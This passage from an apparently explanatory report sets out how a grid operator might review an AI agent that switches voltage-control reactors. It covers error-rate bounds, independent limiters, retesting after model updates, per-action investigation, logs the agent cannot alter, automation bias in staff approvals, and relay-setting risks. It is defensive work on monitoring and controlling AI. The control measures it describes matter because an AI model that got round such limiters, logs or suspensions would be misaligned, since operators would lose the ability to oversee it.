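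Simulation is much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. A single failure in a realistic simulation is a good reason to change the design. Simulation is also the only safe way to test an agent in rare emergencies.

Limiting the consequences of errors matters more than the error rate, because the operator can test the limiter in a few weeks, while demonstrating a low error rate takes decades. After a year of 20 events with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 14%, or almost three wrong actions a year. With the limiter, each wrong action moves voltage by 4 to 8 kV within the permitted range, and staff can reverse it in minutes. Many operators could accept that. Without the limiter, one wrong sequence could trip generators across a region, so even an error rate of 0.1% might be too high.

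### Changes that restart the review

Evidence about one model version applies less well to the next. If a supplier updates the model every six months, no version handles more than about ten real events. Ten events without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, and the trial would have to restart twice a year.

The operator may not know that a change has happened. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a supplier turning on a new feature in an approved product, an employee connecting an approved tool to a new data source, and a model update that shifts the recommendation on an operator's screen. A model update can change a tool's behaviour without altering the configuration record that utilities keep under CIP-010, a NERC standard on changes to critical computer systems. The operator therefore needs its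 own list of changes that restart the review.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All simulated tests and the trial without authority |
| New prompt or instructions | All simulated tests, and a shorter trial without authority |
| New data source | The list of inputs, the tests with missing or false data, and all simulated tests |
| New tool, or another reactor | The whole review |
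| New limiter setting or logic | The worst-case, component and interaction studies |
| New line or power station, or new relay settings nearby | The worst-case and interaction studies |

This is stricter in two ways than NERC's rules for remedial action schemes. When an owner modifies a scheme, NERC requires a review of only the proposed modifications, with a summary of how the rest works. That is reasonable for fixed logic, because an engineer can trace what a change affects. But a new sentence in an agent's prompt might improve its response to high voltage and spoil its response to low voltage, so the operator has to repeat all the tests. NERC also lets owners change the level at which a scheme arms or acts without a new approval. Changing the agent's limiter from 405 to 412 kV needs a review, because a wrong disconnection could then raise the voltage on the weak network to 420 kV.

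For this agent, one planned update a year is probably better than continuous improvement, with urgent security fixes handled separately. CISA instead recommends continuously refining AI models with new operating data to improve their accuracy. It also recommends validating them in simulation before deployment, but frequent updates would still keep resetting the record of real events.

The operator can satisfy the reviewer with a contract that keeps the model version fixed, a technical check that the approved version is running, and a tested way to return to the previous version. The proposal should fail this step if the operator offers only a supplier's promise that updates only make the model better.

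### Investigating each action

With about 20 events a year, the operator can investigate every one. It should assign each investigation to an engineer who did not build the agent, set a deadline of a few working days and let the engineer suspend the agent without asking its sponsors. Owners of remedial action schemes have 120 days, which would be too long here because the agent might act six or seven more times before anyone found a fault.

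The engineer can start from the four questions that owners must answer after a remedial action scheme operates, including whether it did any harm. Events need the same attention when voltage passes 415 or 385 kV and the agent does nothing, when the limiter blocks a command, or when the fixed rule has to act, even though no reactor moves. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving priority to cases where a safeguard was triggered, and automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For this agent, any command blocked by the limiter should remove its authority until the engineer has reported.

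The agent must not be able to change its own logs. CISA advises giving AI a separate identity in them, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of staff and other software. A reviewer can test the logs by choosing an event from the trial and asking the engineer to reconstruct it from them. If the only explanation is one the agent wrote afterwards, the operator isn't ready to give the agent authority.

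### Why relay settings are a harder case

Suppose the operator instead proposed letting the agent edit protective relay settings. A wrong reactor command changes voltage within seconds, and staff can see and reverse it, but a wrong relay setting may have no effect until a fault occurs in the part of the network where the setting matters.

If the agent edits 500 relays a year and gets 1% wrong, it adds five wrong settings a year. If each one stays hidden for ten years on average before a fault or an inspection reveals it, the grid will eventually contain about 50 wrong settings at any time. One large disturbance could expose several at once. The operator would also learn very slowly how good the agent was, because n in the 3/n rule would be the number of faults that tested its settings, not the number of settings it had edited.

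A limiter that acts on live measurements doesn't help, because they look normal while the error is hidden. CISA suggests safety thresholds, alternative sensors or points of human intervention where AI updates control logic. For relay settings, a person has to intervene before anyone loads the new setting. The agent could draft settings, but a separate program should test them against a wide range of simulated faults and heavy loads, and a protection engineer should approve them. The operator should also change only a few relays at a time, so that a shared mistake can't reach the whole network in one day.

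### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed rule instead | A fixed rule or conventional program handles the recorded events about as well as the agent |
| Refuse | The agent could start a cascade and nothing independent can prevent it, or the operator can't establish what the agent has access to, which version is running or what it did |
| Advise only | The recommendations are useful and staff have time to check them, but the operator has not yet shown that errors would do little harm |
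| Act within limits | The worst permitted sequence is harmless even on a weak network with one component broken, a fixed backup acts if the agent doesn't, the trial without authority went well, and a named engineer can suspend the agent |

An agent that only gives advice also carries risk, because staff may approve its recommendations without reading them. Kroposki describes SEA-IT, a generative AI tool that helps control room staff deal with alarms. In one illustration, it asks whether to rerun a power-flow calculation and whether to redispatch generators through AGC. Staff answer both questions with a single letter, although rerunning the calculation is harmless and redispatching changes the output of real power stations. After approving a hundred good recommendations, they may approve the next one out of habit. A grid operator can measure this by including some deliberately bad recommendations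 in simulator training. If staff accept most of them, human approval is not working as a safeguard.

The reactor proposal should be refused as submitted, because it has no independent limiter and the agent could push voltage high enough to trip generators. The operator should install the fixed rule now, since it is cheaper, faster and easier to test. Meanwhile, the agent could advise staff on which reactors to switch.

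After a year of good advice from the agent, giving it limited authority would be defensible on technical grounds. It would still go against CISA's recommendation to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The Australian-led guidance is less restrictive. Under it, organisations would classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and switching one reactor behind a tested limiter has low impact and is easy to reverse. But the fixed rule would already prevent most of the harm, so the operator would have to show that the reduction in switching operations justifies repeating the tests after every update and investigating every action. It probably doesn't for six reactors and 20 events a year.
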